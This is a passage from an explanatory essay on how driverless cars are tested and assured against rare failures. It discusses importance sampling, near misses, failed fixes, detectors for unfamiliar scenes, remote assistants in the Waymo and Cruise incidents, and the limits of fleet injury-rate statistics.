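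A network learns by adjusting its parameters in a direction estimated from a batch of examples. Liu and Feng prove that if only one example in 10^*r* is relevant to safety, the variance of that estimate is at least 10^*r* times what it would be if the training ignored the rest. For one-in-a-million events, the variance is at least a million times larger. They say that existing techniques for rebalancing data can handle ratios up to about a thousand. The proof assumes that ordinary examples contribute nothing on average, which is only roughly true. As a system becomes safer, it also produces fewer dangerous events to learn from.

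One of their remedies is to make rare events common in simulation and then correct for the inflated frequency. Suppose a driver cuts in dangerously on one trip in 10,000, and testers make it happen on half of all simulated trips. The event is then 5,000 times too frequent, so each resulting crash counts as 1/5,000 of a crash. If 10,000 simulated trips produce 20 crashes, the estimated rate is one crash per 2.5 million real trips. Ordinary simulation would need 2.5 million trips, on average, to produce one crash.

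Liu and colleagues used this method, called importance sampling, to estimate Autoware's crash rate in simulated traffic. The simulated drivers reacted to the car and to one another, which produced combinations nobody had scripted. In some roundabouts, the software stopped unexpectedly. The testers had not known about this fault, and the developers fixed it after hearing of it.

*Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, by DNV, which certifies technical systems, describes a similar approach. A statistical model estimates where safe behaviour ends, and testers concentrate their simulator runs there. They keep some runs under ordinary conditions in case the model is wrong. From the results they can calculate a formal upper limit on the failure rate, with 99.9 percent confidence for example. DNV stresses that the limit holds only if the simulator is realistic enough and the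 assumed mix of conditions matches real use.

Those assumptions matter most for the scenes in dispute. *Coverage Driven Metrics (Metrics Episode 5)* (2020), another of Koopman's posts, describes a test car in Australia that misjudged its distance from kangaroos because its software assumed that an animal's feet are on the ground. A billion simulated miles without kangaroos would never have exposed the fault. Simulation suits rare combinations of familiar things better than unfamiliar things, but the simulator still has to model the right behaviour. To reproduce the Cruise crash, a simulator would have needed to allow one car to throw a pedestrian into the path of another.

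### Learning from near misses

Most failures do no harm, and each harmless one is a chance to find a fault early. Suppose each of the 100,000 kinds of failure occurs harmlessly 100 times for every time it is dangerous. A billion test miles would then reveal about 63 percent of the kinds. Fixing those would raise the average distance between dangerous surprises to about 2.7 million miles, compared with 1.01 million if only the dangerous occurrences revealed faults.

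A general fix has the same effect. An example is a rule that keeps a car still after it may have hit a person, however that happened. If one change fixes 100 related kinds of failure at once, the result is again about 2.7 million miles. With both advantages, each group of related kinds would appear about 100 times in the test, and engineers could deal with nearly all of them.

Liu and Feng want near misses in the training data for another reason. A network trained only on crashes gets examples of what to avoid but none of a car getting out of the same situation safely.

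But someone has to notice the near miss, as NHTSA did in the complaints from Ford drivers. Koopman argues that a company has to investigate odd behaviour even when it seems benign. Some faults give little such warning. Cruise's software made the car pull over only after a collision, so ordinary driving would not have revealed that it might drag someone.

Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) point out that a company can't rely on catching each fault as a near miss before it hurts anyone if surprises occur close together. Halloween costumes, a blizzard or a clock change can expose a whole fleet to the same unfamiliar scene before anyone has time to write a fix.

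### When a fix does not work

If half the fixes failed, the first of Koopman's systems would go 2 million miles between surprises after the test instead of 22 billion. The distance for the second system would hardly change, because its fixes achieved little even when they all worked. Failed fixes therefore do the most harm when the critics are right and the faults are few and repeated.

Waymo's trouble with school buses is the best-documented case, and it continued even after a school district helped with training. Audacy reported that one of the company's cars passed a stopped bus in Austin on 25 March 2026, four months after the update meant to prevent this. Koopman suspects that the use of single learned models is part of the cause. Engineers can get sophisticated behaviour from these models with less effort, but when a model learns an unwanted behaviour, it may be hard to work out which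 new examples would remove it. This explanation is speculation, and Waymo has not confirmed it.

An update can also break something that worked, as Waymo's August 2025 release did when it changed how cars behaved beside school buses. In a message to a specialist mailing list (*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, 2025), Koopman warned that every software update may invalidate the miles driven before it. The warning is too strict if it means counting miles from zero again, since most updates leave most behaviour unchanged. A maker can rerun old scenes to check for new faults, but Koopman, Kane and Black note that passing a fixed set of tests only shows that software is free of the faults those tests can find. The maker therefore also needs new variations of the scenes that the engineers did not use while writing the fix.

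### Recognising the unfamiliar

A car that cannot handle every scene could still slow down when it detects one it can't interpret. Koopman once saw a person at the side of the road and a dog in the middle of it. He had no experience of that scene, but he slowed because something looked odd and he knew he didn't understand it. The dog was standing on its hind legs, straining against a leash too thin to see, and Koopman would have hit the leash if he had driven between them.

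Software can try to detect unfamiliar scenes by scoring how far each input lies from the training data. Such a detector checks one scene at a time while the car is driving. Pal and colleagues stress that the Good–Turing estimate instead measures, before release, how much of the world the data fail to cover. A maker needs both, because when a detector seldom raises an alarm, surprises may be rare or the detector may be missing them.

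According to Koopman, learned systems tend to be overconfident about inputs unlike their training data. Rare combinations are especially hard to flag because each object in them is familiar. A detector that considers objects one by one would not flag a person, a pole and a stop sign as unusual. Unstable classification or tracking is sometimes a clue. Uber's system kept reclassifying Elaine Herzberg, and Cruise's lost track of the woman it was about to hit. A rule to brake gently whenever tracking breaks down close to the car would have made use of that clue.

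False alarms are less of an obstacle here than in emergency braking, because the response can be milder. In Koopman's example, a car meets one surprise every million miles, which takes 180 million seconds to drive at an average of 20 mph. If a detector checks once a second and raises a false alarm once in a million checks, it raises about 180 false alarms for every surprise, or one every 5,600 miles. Passengers would barely notice an unnecessary slowdown that rare. At one false alarm in a thousand checks, the car would slow down unnecessarily about every 17 minutes.

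### Remote assistants

Companies that run driverless cars already rely on people to handle some of what the software cannot. Koopman thinks robotaxis are not viable for general use without remote assistants, and sets four conditions for relying on these assistants safely. The car has to detect when it needs help and request it. The assistant has to understand the situation, which may mean reviewing what happened before the request. The assistant also needs enough time and control to resolve the situation. Finally, the company has to keep assistants' mistakes rare, because the car often cannot detect them.

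An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 met the first condition and still went wrong. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car with nobody inside was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children. The car sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

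The car had done what advocates of caution want, but the human it consulted made it less safe. A rule that a human's "No" cannot override a stop arm the car has detected might have prevented this, though the NTSB has not yet said what the car had detected. Companies told a US senator that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites this incident as a reason to doubt the companies.

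Seven companies refused to tell the same inquiry how often their cars request help, which matters for Koopman's fourth condition. If assistants give one wrong answer in 1,000, a car that requests help once every 100 miles receives a wrong answer every 100,000 miles, while a car that requests help once every 10,000 miles receives one every 10 million.

Markey's office also criticises Waymo for employing half its assistants overseas without requiring them to hold a US driving licence, and for their longer signal delay, which is 250 milliseconds compared with 150 for assistants in the United States. The delay matters little when a stationary car is waiting for advice, since Koopman estimates that an assistant may need tens of seconds to understand a complex scene. The lack of a US licence matters more when the assistant must answer a question about American traffic law, although the assistant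 who made the school bus error was in the United States.

Remote help cannot prevent a crash that develops in seconds, and even Cruise's assistants connected too late to prevent the dragging. In *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, Koopman (2026) therefore wants the car to reduce the danger before calling for help.

Help can also run short when many cars need it at once. On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask an assistant to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the requests created a backlog, so some cars waited and added to the congestion. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault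 in the cars' software.

Suppose 1,000 cars each request help once an hour and each answer takes a minute. Seventeen assistants could just keep up. If a power cut makes every car request help ten times an hour, the company needs 167 assistants. Waymo responded partly by giving its cars information about outages so that they would request help less often, but this doesn't prepare them for other unexpected events that affect many cars at once. Koopman wants companies to plan staffing for earthquakes and hurricanes in advance. A company could show it is ready by rehearsing a surge in requests and publishing how long the cars waited.

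### What total injury rates can settle

Defenders of driverless cars can fairly reply to much of this that crash totals already include the injuries from rare failures, however many kinds there are. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, well below its human benchmark. That figure includes crashes from rare combinations, common scenes and other drivers' mistakes. So even without a list of the rare scenes, we know the long tail caused at most 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in the places and conditions where the cars drove.

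Injuries are also frequent enough to measure fairly soon. RAND put the US rate in 2013 at 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 70 times the death rate. A fleet would need to drive about 4 million miles without an injury to show with 95 percent confidence that its injury rate was below the human one, and about 275 million miles without a death to show the same for its death rate. CleanTechnica's *Why Autonomous Vehicles Need Billions of Miles* (2025) reports that Jonathan Slotkin compared the results from about 100 million Waymo miles to a clinical trial stopped early because the treatment works. The article argues that it is too soon to trust the trend. Slotkin has the better case on injuries, but CleanTechnica has the better case on deaths because 100 million miles is well short of 275 million.

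A system with a low injury rate can still have a long tail of rare failures. A rate of 0.67 per million miles could come from 67,000 kinds of failure that each cause an injury once every 100 billion miles. Such a system could be much safer than human drivers and still be almost impossible to improve by fixing one failure at a time.

Koopman and Widen (2024) object in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that a lower total can hide a transfer of risk from one group to another. Waymo's published figures so far give little support to this concern, because injury crashes with pedestrians and cyclists also fell sharply. Past totals are also weak evidence about a failure that would affect a whole fleet at once, because such a failure could cause more injuries in a day than years of ordinary driving.

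The limit also applies only to the kind of driving in the data, so Waymo's low injury rate on city streets could not rule out the trouble Waymo later had with closed freeway lanes.
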